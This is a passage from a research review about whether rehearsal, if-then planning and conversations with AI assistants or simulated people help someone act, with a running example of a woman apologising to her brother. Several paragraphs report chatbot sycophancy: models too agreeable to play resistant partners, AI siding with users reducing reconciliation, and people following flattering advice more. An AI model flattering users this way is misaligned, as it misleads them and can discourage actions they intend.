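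Most of the participants (13,909) were in just two trials, in which people taking online courses did an eight-minute version of the exercise. The effects on course completion were 0.09 and 0.06, and neither differed reliably from zero. In the original analysis, the exercise helped learners in individualist cultures but not in collectivist ones. The overall average is much higher than the effect in either trial because the pooling method gives small studies considerable weight.

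Wang and colleagues also compared ways of delivering the exercise. The average effect was 0.465 in the 16 studies in which a person led it and 0.277 in 6 studies in which people worked from a document, online or on paper. They left out the two large online trials because those would have dominated the document group. Including them would have lowered that group's average and widened the gap.

These two figures don't justify placing an AI assistant somewhere between them, even though it asks questions like a person and, like a document, leaves the user alone with a screen. Nobody randomly assigned participants to a person or a document across these studies, which also differed in their goals and participants. In 11 of the 16 person-led studies, the only measure was what participants said they had done, and someone who has spent an hour with a friendly researcher may want to report success.

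If the gap is real, how much an assistant could help depends on its cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that people form a relationship with the experimenter, or that people working alone write poor plans and feel less committed to them. An assistant could probably help with poor plans, by asking Ruth what "get in touch" means, but she might not feel as committed to a plan she had made with software. Breitwieser and Reinelt found no reliable benefit from an experimenter's help in 14 studies in which children made their own plans, which casts some doubt on the idea that help with wording explains the gap. But 14 studies are too few to rule out a benefit, and adults may differ. Only trials of assistants can show whether they work better than a person, worse than a worksheet or somewhere in between.

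### When a plan gets in the way

The processes that make plans work also have drawbacks, which Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer discuss alongside the benefits in *Goal Implementation*. For example, Wang and colleagues warn that a concrete plan makes the planned cue easier to recognise but other opportunities harder to notice. Ruth's brother might ring on Thursday to ask about their mother's boiler, in a better mood than he has been in for months. If she has planned to apologise on Sunday, she may talk about the boiler and hang up without apologising.

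A plan can also trigger the wrong response. In *More than planned*, Bieleke (2018) reports three experiments in which people sorted objects as quickly and accurately as they could. Their plans carried over to situations that resembled the planned one, which helped when the planned response was correct and hurt when a different one was needed. If Ruth's brother sounds cold because he has just had bad news, she should ask what has happened before she says her prepared sentence.

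Plans don't make people entirely rigid, though. In three experiments by Legrand and colleagues, which Bieleke and colleagues review, 240 students had to pick a matching card as fast as possible. Picking the card that appeared first was quickest but had an unpleasant consequence. The table shows how often students picked that card in the first and last quarters of each experiment.

| Consequence | Students with only a goal | Students with an if-then plan |
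|---|---|---|
| Hearing white noise | 73.6% → 60.2% | 72.4% → 70.0% |
| Pressing a key repeatedly | 73.4% → 63.4% | 73.8% → 76.6% |
| Losing money | 59.9% → 39.0% | 72.1% → 30.5% |

Students with a plan put up with a minor nuisance for longer, but they abandoned the plan when it cost them money. Ruth needs roughly the same from her script. An awkward silence shouldn't stop her, but she should be able to drop the script if her brother is in real distress. However, card-matching is very different from a family quarrel, and she will have to decide whether to drop the script while she is upset.

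Planning may also make failure feel worse. Bieleke and colleagues suggest that if a plan makes a goal seem easier, people may blame themselves more when they miss it. They offer this as an idea for future research and point to evidence that habitual planners tend to feel uncomfortable when they make no progress. If Ruth closes the dishwasher on Sunday and still doesn't ring, she may conclude that she is a coward, even if she only chose a bad evening.

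A second plan can deal with some of these problems. Wang and colleagues recommend deciding in advance to make a new plan if the first one fails. Ruth could also plan for an earlier chance: "If we speak before Sunday, then I will apologise before we talk about anything else."

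## How practising with a simulated person builds skill, and where it stops

An if-then plan may get Ruth to ring her brother on Sunday, but it does little to prepare her for the conversation. She could practise that with the assistant playing her brother. Unlike imagining next summer, practising makes her find the words, and the simulated brother can react badly.

In trials, a short practice session with feedback has changed how people talk, at least to another simulated person or a stranger. Practice without feedback has had much less effect. None of these trials has shown an improvement in the real conversation people were practising for.

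### How a practice session works

1. Ruth describes her brother: what she said to him, how he sounds when he is hurt, and what he is likely to reply. The model knows nothing else about him.
2. The model plays him, and she answers as she would on the phone.
3. The assistant gives feedback, either after each reply or at the end, and may suggest other wordings.
4. She tries again, perhaps with a colder brother.

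The role-play itself is mainly meant to reduce fear and build confidence. If Ruth gets through his flat "hello" several times and keeps talking, she may find it less frightening on Sunday. Feedback should build skill by pointing out problems she may not notice, such as opening her apology with an excuse. A second attempt lets her use the feedback while she remembers it. Confidence can grow without skill, so she could feel much calmer and still apologise badly.

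Some systems let users choose how the simulated person reacts. *Conversation Coach* (Wu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon's managers use to rehearse performance reviews aloud. The manager picks one of three personalities for the employee (direct, conflict-avoidant or analytical) and one of three reactions to bad news (defensive, withdrawn or distressed). Ruth doesn't know what mood her brother will be in, so she might also want to practise with several versions of him.

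### What feedback adds

In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared practice with and without feedback. Their 94 participants, in the US and UK, had less than a year of counselling experience. In a 75-minute online session, everyone counselled one simulated patient by text for ten minutes, practised with a second for twenty, and then counselled a third for ten.

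During the middle conversation, a randomly chosen half of the participants could also read feedback on each reply they had sent. The feedback pointed out strengths and weaknesses, gave reasons and offered an alternative reply. The researchers then used software to label the replies in the first and last conversations. The table shows how the share of each kind of reply changed, in percentage points. A "reflection" restates something a patient has said or implied.

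| Kind of reply | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15 (*p* = .001) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 (*p* = .32) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 (*p* = .30) |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 (*p* = .91) |

Louie and colleagues conclude that feedback improved reflections and questions, because only the feedback group showed reliable increases in them. But the two groups did not differ reliably in how much they changed. Everyone also met the same three patients in the same order, and the last patient was less open about feelings, which could have changed people's replies regardless of what they had learned. Comparing the groups avoids that problem and supports a benefit of feedback only for empathy (*d* = 0.72).

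Much of that gap comes from the fall in empathy after practice without feedback. Louie and colleagues had no group that skipped the practice, so they cannot say whether the practice or the less forthcoming patient caused the fall, though they suggest both contributed. They had instructed the simulated patients to resist advice, and both groups gave bad advice less often. But the patients did not respond differently to empathy, so people practising without feedback had little reason to keep showing it.

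People may therefore learn whatever works on the simulation. If the simulated brother softens each time Ruth explains why she was tired and upset that evening, she will practise explaining herself, though her real brother may not want to hear her explanation at all.

The software that labelled the replies was trained on the same expert comments as the software that gave the feedback. The trial therefore partly measures how far people adopted the standard they had just been taught, not only whether a patient would feel better understood.

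A larger experiment also found that feedback matters. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 US adults comfort three simulated people dealing with troubles such as losing a job or a parent. After the first and second conversations, participants received feedback from an AI coach, watched two videos totalling about a minute and a half, did both, or did neither.

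| Between conversations | People who improved by more than measurement error would explain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9% |
| Videos | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 21.6% |
| Both | 26.3% |

On average, the coach raised scores by about one standard deviation, and the videos raised them by about half as much. But nearly four in five people with the coach did not improve by more than measurement error could explain. People who received nothing between conversations hardly changed, which again suggests that people learn little from repetition alone, at least over three short attempts.

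The same model, GPT-4o, played the people in trouble, coached the participants and scored them. To check the scores, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 other people to choose the more empathic of two conversations, and these people tended to choose the one with the higher score. The researchers estimate that an observer would prefer a reply written after coaching about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to those choices implies about 58%, with 50% being chance. Other people could notice the effect of the coaching, though it was probably not dramatic.

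### Feeling ready and being ready

In the counsellor trial, people who practised without feedback became 0.36 points more confident, on a scale from 0 to 7, in their ability to listen, ask open questions and reflect feelings. Their empathy fell over the same period. At the start, they ranked themselves on average 11.6 percentile points lower than their performance on these skills warranted, and at the end 5.7 points higher. Their shift towards overconfidence was not reliably larger than that of the feedback group (*p* = .19), so the trial doesn't show that feedback prevented it.

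The weakest performers overestimated themselves most. Regression to the mean probably explains some of that pattern, because the bottom group includes people who usually perform better but did badly in those ten minutes.

Kumar and colleagues found an even wider gap. After their conversations, 87% of participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the software rated only 9% as having done so effectively. People who rated themselves higher did not score higher, and neither did people who described themselves as more empathic in general. Ruth may care deeply about her brother's feelings without knowing how to show it, and feeling ready after a practice session does not prove that she can.

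### From a simulated person to a real one

Psychologists call it transfer when people use a skill outside the setting in which they learned it. For Ruth, a second simulated conversation would be the closest to her practice, and a conversation with a stranger playing a part would be further from it. The phone call with her brother is the furthest, and it is the only one she cares about.

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that came closer to a real quarrel than most later ones have. The system used GPT-4 to simulate conflicts, guided by a theory that distinguishes three ways of arguing: discussing what each side needs, appealing to rules and fairness, and using threats. Before writing each reply, it selected how the opponent would argue and estimated how close the conflict was to a resolution. Users could also see alternatives to their own messages and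 explore how the opponent would respond to them.

All 40 participants watched a four-minute lesson and could read a list of strategies. Half then practised on simulated conflicts. Finally, each participant had a ten-turn argument by text with a researcher, who acted out a conflict the participant had not seen. The researcher did not know who had practised.

Those who had practised used threats or other coercion an average of 1.0 times per conversation, compared with 2.9 times for the others, a 67% reduction. They also referred to each side's needs (3.0 times against 1.5) and made proposals (2.9 against 1.5) about twice as often. They did not do reliably better on a quiz about the strategies, so they seem to have gained more practical skill than knowledge.

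The 67% figure refers to certain kinds of message in one acted argument straight after training. It does not measure whether people went on to have fewer quarrels or settle more of them. The practice group also received all its extra training at once, so the study cannot separate the effect of the simulated opponent from that of the feedback or the additional time. Skill did not always overcome temper, either. One participant who had practised still barely cooperated, explained that "I am stubborn by nature", and did not want a rude opponent to win.

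After arguing with the researcher, both groups described themselves as less cooperative than they had at the start. Shaikh and colleagues think a live conflict made people judge themselves more realistically. The novice counsellors, who met only simulated patients, became slightly more confident. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that the human opponent caused this contrast, but this would be worth testing.

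In a smaller study, *FaciliTrain* (2026), people practised leading a discussion among simulated participants, and neither those with AI feedback nor those without it improved significantly. The study had only about a dozen people, so it could easily have missed a real improvement.

| Study | Where researchers looked for a benefit | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Louie and colleagues | A different simulated patient | More empathy with feedback than without |
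| Kumar and colleagues | Two more simulated people | More empathy with feedback or videos |
| *FaciliTrain* | A simulated group | No significant gain |
| Shaikh and colleagues | A researcher acting out a conflict | Fewer threats, more cooperation |
| Wu and colleagues | Real employees whose managers had practised | No reliable difference in job satisfaction |

The Amazon study is the only one in the table that measured an outcome for the real person in the conversation, and its result is inconclusive. Wu and colleagues compared employees whose ratings had fallen and whose managers had used the tool with similar employees whose managers had not. Job satisfaction differed by 4.3 percentage points, but the sample was too small to detect a difference of less than about 13. Managers also chose when to practise, and they practised disproportionately before their hardest conversations. The researchers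 adjusted for tenure, job type and earlier ratings, but could not adjust for everything that makes a conversation hard.

Training is starting to move out of the laboratory. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes a five-week experiment that compared ways of reviewing a practice session with 25 students on a graduate psychotherapy course. The students questioned the AI's suggestions and debated whether their own replies were better, which is encouraging for the quality of their learning, although they were still in a classroom rather than with a client.

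Ruth's call to her brother is even further from the scenarios studied. Kumar and colleagues point out that their scenarios involved strangers, acquaintances or colleagues, while relatives draw on a shared history. A sentence that a stranger would find kind may remind her brother of an old argument. Ruth might learn from practice to apologise before explaining, which probably works with most people, but she can't learn from it which phrases he is tired of hearing.

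### How lifelike the other person is

People usually find simulated partners convincing. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, 91% rated the troubles as quite or very realistic, and at least 88 of the 94 novice counsellors rated each patient as authentic. But they were judging whether a stranger was believable. The differences between simulated and real people are easier to see when researchers compare them directly.

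*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that when GPT-4o played the customer in customer-service conversations, it was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for real customers. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0% of real customers' turns. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) also found that real customers were more direct, more emotional and often more confrontational than simulated ones when a service had failed them.

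According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), the main fault is that models fail to show willingness declining in the particular people who do become less willing, so making the simulation ruder all round would not solve the problem. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) reports that simulated conversations differ greatly from human ones in how often people contradict themselves or fail to cooperate. Most of this evidence comes from customers and formal meetings, and newer models may do better. Still, Ruth most needs to practise with these behaviours, since her brother may say he is fine, go quiet and then find a reason to hang up.

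The agreeableness behind sycophancy also makes it hard for a model to play someone who resists, a problem Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore (2025) note with simulated patients in *Scaffolding Empathy*. When Shaikh and colleagues simply asked GPT-4 to act out a conflict, the opponent began offering solutions before the user had tried to resolve anything. When they made the model estimate how close the conflict was to a resolution, but gave it no theory of what helps, the opponent stayed angry whatever the user said. The model needed both the estimate and the theory for the opponent to hold out until the user had sent several cooperative messages and then give way.

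Newer systems keep a record of the simulated person's state. Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, built a simulated witness for lawyers who are learning to question people under oath. The program represents qualities such as composure, knowledge and agreeableness as numbers from 0 to 1. It calculates the stress of each question as follows:

stress = 0.5 × pressure + 0.3 × sensitivity of the topic + 0.2 × leading question

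The last term is 1 if the question suggests its own answer and 0 otherwise. Stress lowers the witness's composure, which then gradually returns to its usual level. In blind comparisons, lawyers did not systematically prefer real testimony to simulated testimony. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to couples therapy in *Simulating Couple Conflict*, taking a simulated couple through stages such as escalation and de-escalation. Twenty-one licensed therapists found this version more realistic than one that used only a written prompt.

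Vetticaden and colleagues assess separately whether a witness is realistic and whether it is useful for training. To be useful, a simulated brother has to react to Ruth's choices roughly as her real brother would, cooling when she makes an excuse and slowly softening when she doesn't, but he doesn't need the real one's jokes or opinions. Even a very capable model can only infer those reactions from what she says about him. If she describes him as unforgiving because she feels guilty, the simulated brother will be unforgiving too.

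The likeness can also fade during a session. At Amazon, simulated employees gradually lost their assigned personalities in conversations of 15 turns or more.

### When practice puts off the conversation

None of these trials counted how many people practised a conversation and then never had it, so any account of how practice could replace the real conversation is an inference. The research makes some of these accounts more plausible than others.

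Ruth could keep rehearsing because a simulated phone call, unlike a real one, can start over whenever she stumbles, and the assistant can always find something to improve. One novice counsellor, who received suggestions on six of seven replies, felt that "nothing's ever going to be right for this AI". Feedback could teach Ruth but also delay her call if she takes every suggestion as proof that she isn't ready. More attempts without feedback would probably delay the call too, and she would learn little from them.

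Amazon's managers did not behave this way. Only 22% came back for another session in six months, half of all sessions lasted less than two and a quarter minutes, and use peaked at four times its average rate in the two weeks before reviews were due. Too little practice may have been the bigger problem. Managers completed 36% of the practice conversations they began, and 23% of those who completed one asked for feedback, so only about 8% of attempts reached the feedback, which seems to matter most. But a manager has to hold the review by a set date whether or not the practice went well, while Ruth has no deadline and so has more room to postpone.

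A polished script brings a different risk. If Ruth has memorised four good sentences and her brother interrupts the first to ask whether their mother put her up to this, she may freeze or carry on reciting. Bieleke's sorting experiments showed that a prepared response can come out in the wrong situation. But people can practise without memorising lines. Participants with Kumar and colleagues' AI coach used one of its full suggested phrases in only 1.3% of their next conversations, although about a quarter of those conversations contained a short fragment such as "it sounds like". They mostly learned what kind of thing to say. Ruth would get more from practising a reply to five different reactions once each than from perfecting her reply to one.

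If the simulated brother forgave her every time, the exercise would become a positive fantasy. Too much resistance is also unhelpful. Some novice counsellors felt discouraged when simulated patients rejected everything they offered, and one pointed out that real people often agree just to end a conversation. Her real brother might do that too, and she could find a quick "it's fine" harder to answer than anger.

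### Rehearsal and fear

Fear is the most likely reason for Ruth to rehearse again instead of ringing. Each session lets her feel she is dealing with the quarrel without facing the part that frightens her. But a simulated call could also make the real one less frightening. This is the idea behind exposure therapy, in which people with phobias or severe anxiety repeatedly face what they fear, often starting with an easier version.

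Trials of virtual reality exposure come closest to testing whether a simulation can help. *Effectiveness of virtual reality therapy in the treatment of anxiety disorders* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 studies with 3,182 participants and found that virtual reality therapy reduced anxiety more than conventional treatment did, by 0.95 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.22). The effect is large, but it is an effect on symptoms, and someone can feel less anxious and still not do what they were anxious about.

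Comparisons with real-life exposure are less favourable to simulation. In most of the six social anxiety studies covered by the review *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders*, virtual and real exposure worked about equally well. One of the six, by Kampmann and colleagues, measured how long people spoke, which is closer to action. Both kinds of exposure improved speaking time compared with being on a waiting list, but real exposure brought broader benefits overall. *Tips for Effective Implementation of Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy in Phobias* describes an analysis of 22 trials with 703 participants, in which virtual exposure worked as well as real exposure straight after treatment but less well later. Longer-term evidence is often missing. Of the 29 experimental studies in *The Effects of Virtual Reality in Targeting Transdiagnostic Factors for Mental Health*, 11 had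 no follow-up.

These results are evidence against the idea that facing a simulation is just a way of avoiding the real situation. Simulated exposure may even help because people are willing to do it. The Danish trial *Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy With Virtual Reality Exposure Versus In-Vivo Exposure* began from the observation that clinics often skip real-life exposure because it is hard to arrange and unpleasant for both patient and therapist.

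An assistant that types or talks is far less immersive than a headset, but that may not matter much. In the pilot trial *Virtual Reality Exposure‐Enhanced Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (CBT + VRE)*, 51 adolescents with social anxiety had therapy with either virtual or imagined exposure to feared situations, or were put on a waiting list. Symptoms fell substantially in both therapy groups, but with 17 people in each group, the trial was too small to show which therapy worked better. *Facing fears in virtual worlds*, a review of treatment for young people, describes two more studies in which virtual exposure reduced distress about as much as spoken or imagined exposure.

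The larger difference is that these patients were in a treatment programme. A therapist can choose a scene that is frightening enough, encourage the patient to stay in it, and follow it with a real situation. Ruth, alone with her phone, can close the app the moment her simulated brother turns cold. She would feel better at once, and she could learn from that relief to escape at the same point next time.

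How she responds when the scene frightens her is therefore more informative than how calm she feels at the end. If she lets the simulated brother hang up on her, stays with the feeling and keeps to her plan to ring on Sunday, she is using practice much as a therapist would use exposure. If she restarts the scene whenever he sounds hurt and puts off the real call for another week, she is probably using practice to avoid her brother.

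## What trials of assistants show about later action

Someone could rehearse an apology to their brother with an assistant many times and never ring him. In some trials of assistants that give advice or help people set goals, participants reported days or weeks later what they had done. Those who had used an assistant generally reported doing at least as much as the comparison group. But nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and little of it shows what people would have done without the conversation.

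### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports the largest of these trials, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025, the researchers recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered 16 questions about their own situation, and then talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models.

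The researchers randomly assigned people to one of nine versions of the conversation. In eight, the chatbot gave advice on the chosen subject. These eight differed in whether the chatbot had instructions to stress safety, whether it had instructions to give specific, actionable advice, and whether it could see the person's details and earlier answers. In the ninth, people chatted about a hobby or interest. A separate program screened every reply and replaced any it classed as harmful.

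About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. The gap of 16 percentage points is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.4.

Giving the chatbot personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about eight percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could fit its advice to people's circumstances, and that an assistant that remembers many conversations might have a larger effect.

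Asking for actionable advice made no reliable difference, but it also hardly changed how often the chatbot gave advice. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about nine in ten of the chatbot's messages in the advice groups contained advice, and the instruction raised that share by only about two percentage points. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether concrete advice works better than vague advice.

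The researchers used an AI model to grade how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse each person's main piece of advice was. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% of people said they had followed it, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems.

Following the advice did not improve well-being in a lasting way compared with chatting about hobbies. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly worse than the hobby group on a combined measure from ten questionnaires, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed advice reported better well-being than people who didn't, but this was equally true when the advice was about a hobby. The people who followed advice may have already been readier to make changes, or more inclined to give the researchers good news.

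### Following advice and doing what one meant to do

Weeks after a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot about a personal problem, three-quarters of participants said they had done something it suggested. Some were probably exaggerating, but most probably weren't. These results count against the claim that talking to an AI generally replaces action. If the conversation usually left people feeling that they had dealt with the problem, few would have acted on the chatbot's suggestions.

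A narrower claim still stands, that a conversation can make one particular wanted act less likely. Suppose 100 people who mean to apologise to a sibling ask an assistant for advice, and it suggests writing down what they want to say and then ringing. Seventy-five write something down, and 30 of those also ring. All 75 can truthfully say they followed the advice. But if 40 would have rung without the conversation, it has led to ten fewer apologies.

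Advice can also discourage action. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were less willing to repair a quarrel when an AI had taken their side than when it had criticised them. If an assistant told Ruth that she owed her brother nothing and she didn't call him, she could say she had followed its advice. Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them more, although the analysis was exploratory and the researchers did not vary flattery at random.

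The hobby group is a good comparison for well-being but a poor one for action. Following a suggestion to try a new board game, for example, doesn't show that someone would have dealt with a problem at work. The hobby group also received fewer suggestions, with advice in only about four in ten messages, so the 16-point gap may partly reflect how much advice each group received.

Yet the hobby group had also answered questions about their health, career or relationships before the conversation. If the researchers had asked everyone to name a step they wanted to take on that problem, and later asked whether they took it, the hobby group's answers would have given an estimate of *p*₀, the chance of acting without a conversation about the problem. The published results are about advice instead. The trial also had no group without a conversation, so it cannot show whether chatting to an AI, whatever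 the topic, affects what people do.

Finally, the trial tested one session of advice. Ruth might instead ask for a scene in which her brother forgives her, practise the phone call five times or come back every evening for comfort. Someone who comes back every evening could gradually put off acting, and a trial of one conversation with a follow-up already arranged would not reveal this.

### Better plans and weaker intentions

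An assistant can also help people decide what to do without recommending anything. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of such a conversation are useful. They randomly assigned 543 people in the UK to one of five chatbots, which asked them to set a personal goal and make an if-then plan. Sessions typically took 10 to 15 minutes.

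The simplest chatbot worked like a form, explaining what makes a good goal and a good plan and then letting people type in their own. A second guided them through the task one step at a time with scripted messages. A third added suggestions to this guidance, using GPT-4o to write three examples suited to each person. A fourth supplemented the guidance with feedback instead of suggestions. If someone planned to act "this evening", it asked for a more definite cue and would not move on until it had one. The fifth combined guidance, suggestions and feedback.

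Raters scored the goals and plans from 0 to 4, and participants rated their own commitment and intention. The table shows the averages.

| Chatbot | How specific the goal was | Quality of the if-then plan | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act (apparently 1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
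| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

Guidance improved goals and plans, even without a language model, and feedback improved them much further. Adding only suggestions to the guidance had no added benefit. People can apparently read three good examples and still write a vague plan, but they usually supply the missing detail when a chatbot waits for it.

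Although the plans were better, intention to carry them out was about half a standard deviation lower with the full chatbot than with the form (*p* = .005). The result for commitment is less clear because the published figures disagree. The averages differ by 0.26, but the formal comparison gives a fall of only 0.10, which is not statistically significant.

Schimpf and colleagues suggest that people's intentions may have weakened because working out the details showed them how much effort the goal would take, or because the chatbot's persistence made the goal feel less like their own. They add that a weaker intention can be a sensible response to seeing more clearly what the goal involves. For example, Ruth might feel certain that she will "sort things out" with her brother, then hesitate once she has to pick an evening to do it.

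People may also have been rating different things, because each rated how strongly they intended to do the action they had written down. It is easier to be sure of "exercise more" than of "run for half an hour on Tuesday after work", so someone with a specific plan could give a lower rating and still be just as likely to exercise.

The experiment ended before anyone could act, so it can't show which plans people carried out. Earlier research suggests that the two changes could roughly cancel out in their effects on action. This fall in intention might lower action by a *d* of about 0.3, based on Webb and Sheeran's ratio of behaviour change to intention change, while a good if-then plan might raise it by 0.15 to 0.3. These figures are only an illustration, but they show why a developer shouldn't judge an assistant by the quality of its plans.

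### Progress after two weeks with a career coach

Some of the same researchers then ran the career-coaching trial. After two weeks, people who had used an AI coach did better than those who had no support, but not reliably better than those who had completed a written questionnaire. Unlike in the five-chatbot experiment, commitment straight after the session did not differ reliably between the groups, so a conversation that improves people's goals doesn't necessarily weaken their commitment.

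People who used the AI coach again set more specific goals, which averaged 2.04 on the same scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.85 after the questionnaire and 0.75 with no support. But specificity was only weakly correlated with progress (0.14), and it no longer reliably predicted progress once Schimpf and colleagues controlled for how accountable people felt and which group they were in.

Progress meant agreeing with statements such as "I feel like I am on track with my goal plan". Even in the AI group, the average was 3.45 on a seven-point scale, below the midpoint. Two features of the trial make the comparison between groups harder to interpret:

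- The groups were pursuing different kinds of goals. About 40% of the goals set with the AI coach had nothing to do with a career, compared with 13% in the group without support and 11% in the questionnaire group. Progress may come faster in some parts of life than in others.
- In the group without support, 24 of the 105 people analysed had not recorded a written goal, compared with none in the AI group. At the follow-up, these people had no wording of their own to go back to. Some of the AI coach's advantage over no support may come simply from getting people to write a goal down.

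The questionnaire comparison is more useful for Ruth because it measures what a conversation adds to thinking the matter through on paper. With about 110 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

### Fifteen days of turning regrets into plans

Many regrets recur. For example, someone may snap at a partner every time they discuss money and think afterwards about what they should have said. In *Breaking Negative Cycles*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) built a system to help people turn such thoughts into plans and tested it with 20 people for 15 days.

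Participants recorded voice notes on their phones when the problem came up. On days 5, 10 and 15, they read the transcripts, thought of what they could have done differently, named obstacles and wrote if-then plans for the days ahead. A researcher gave instructions and kept time by video call. The study tested a way of reflecting that an assistant might use, but it didn't test an assistant, because the system had no AI conversation partner.

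Ten people answered simple, open questions, and the other ten answered prompts based on the psychologist James Gross's account of how people regulate emotion. The prompts covered choosing which situations to enter, changing a situation, directing attention within it, reinterpreting it and managing the reaction once it has begun. If Ruth used them, she might plan to ring rather than wait for another family dinner, or to think of her brother's coldness as hurt instead of contempt.

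At each session, participants said how many of their planned actions they had tried. The guided group reported trying about 1.2 more actions per five-day period than the other group (*p* = .036). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 2.3, so the true difference could be negligible. The gap also narrowed over the last five days.

Members of the guided group wrote an average of 6.53 plans per session, compared with 3.33 in the other group, so they had more to try. They wrote about three more plans than the other group and tried about one more. This may be a real gain in action, but it doesn't show that they were better at carrying out any given plan. For someone like Ruth, who has one important call to make, the share of plans carried out matters more than the number.

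With ten people in each group, one or two unusually busy or enthusiastic participants could have produced much of the difference. Some of the study's other results look more certain than they are. The *p*-values for how many plans and obstacles people wrote are below one in a billion, which is far too small for 20 people given the size of the differences, apparently because repeated entries from the same person were counted as if they came from different people.

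Both groups also became better at noticing when a way of coping wasn't working and at changing it. However, every group used the system, so the improvement could have come from the passage of time, from expecting to improve or from regular meetings with a researcher. One person who had answered the open questions said in an interview, "I often repeated myself ... I wasn't moving forward," which suggests how reflection can stall.

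### Coaches that come back and ask

Coaching trials follow people for longer, and some began before modern language models existed. *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) compared two ten-month trials with undergraduates at a UK business school. In the first, which started in 2017, students had six monthly video sessions with a professional coach. In the second, which started in 2019, students used Coach Vici, a scripted chatbot that helped them set goals and asked about their progress.

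Students named two goals and rated how successful they had been and how difficult each goal was. The researchers multiplied the two ratings and averaged the results. Each trial had its own comparison group, which received a fact sheet and set goals without a coach.

| Group | Score at the start | After six months of coaching | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coach | 27.7 | 41.3 | 41.2 |
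| Comparison group for the human coach | 26.0 | 33.5 | 37.7 |
| Chatbot coach | 26.1 | 39.4 | 41.1 |
| Comparison group for the chatbot | 27.2 | 34.6 | 35.0 |

After six months, both coached groups scored higher than both comparison groups, and the chatbot users scored almost the same as the students with human coaches. Terblanche and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was as effective as a human coach for this narrow purpose. They suggest that it made up for its lack of intelligence by asking about progress every time, which a human coach might forget to do.

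The comparison is weaker than a single trial of both kinds of coach would have been. The researchers did not randomly assign students to human coaches or the chatbot, and the two trials took place in different years, the second of which continued into the COVID-19 pandemic. Students could still use the chatbot during the last three months, whereas human coaching had ended by then. Only 148 of the 268 students in the chatbot trial completed every survey, compared with 179 of 210 in the human-coaching trial. The score also includes difficulty, so it could rise without further progress if a student decided that a goal was harder than expected.

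Students who talked to a coach for months did not report achieving less than those without one. Students who used the chatbot more often also reported larger gains, though one would expect smaller gains if each conversation replaced some action. But they may have used it more because they were making progress and had something to report.

Later studies have begun to measure specific behaviour, mostly exercise. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, cite a review of 19 trials of older chatbots in which people walked an average of 735 more steps a day. In their own six-week study, 13 people used three WhatsApp coaching chatbots that differed in empathy. A text message reminded them every 48 hours to check in, and the chatbot then asked whether they had done the activity they had discussed.

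Participants struggled to tell the three coaches apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their step counts rose more on average with the more empathetic versions. This is weak evidence because the group was very small, and it cannot show that coaching made people walk more because everyone had a coach. Still, it is a reason for caution about assuming that warmth from a chatbot reduces effort, or that people can tell which conversations help them act.

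Potel and Kumashiro (2026) reviewed studies in education and health in *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* and found that purpose-built coaching chatbots can improve diet and exercise in the short term, but that lasting effects are inconsistent. In one ten-week pilot, a simple digital coach increased physical activity, but the gain did not last once people used it on their own. In a long trial with dieting children, adding AI did not improve sustained weight loss. Many of the studies were small or had no control group. Potel and Kumashiro also found hardly any research on people using general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as coaches, which is how Ruth would probably use one.

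Some recent trials measure only feelings or the relationship with the coach. Barger (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*, asked people to rate their working relationship with either a human coach or a simulated AI coach after a one-hour session. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 US students either to use Flourish, an AI well-being app, for six weeks or to wait for it. After conversations, the app suggests activities such as complimenting someone. By the end, its users reported more positive feelings (*d* = 0.33) and a greater sense of belonging.

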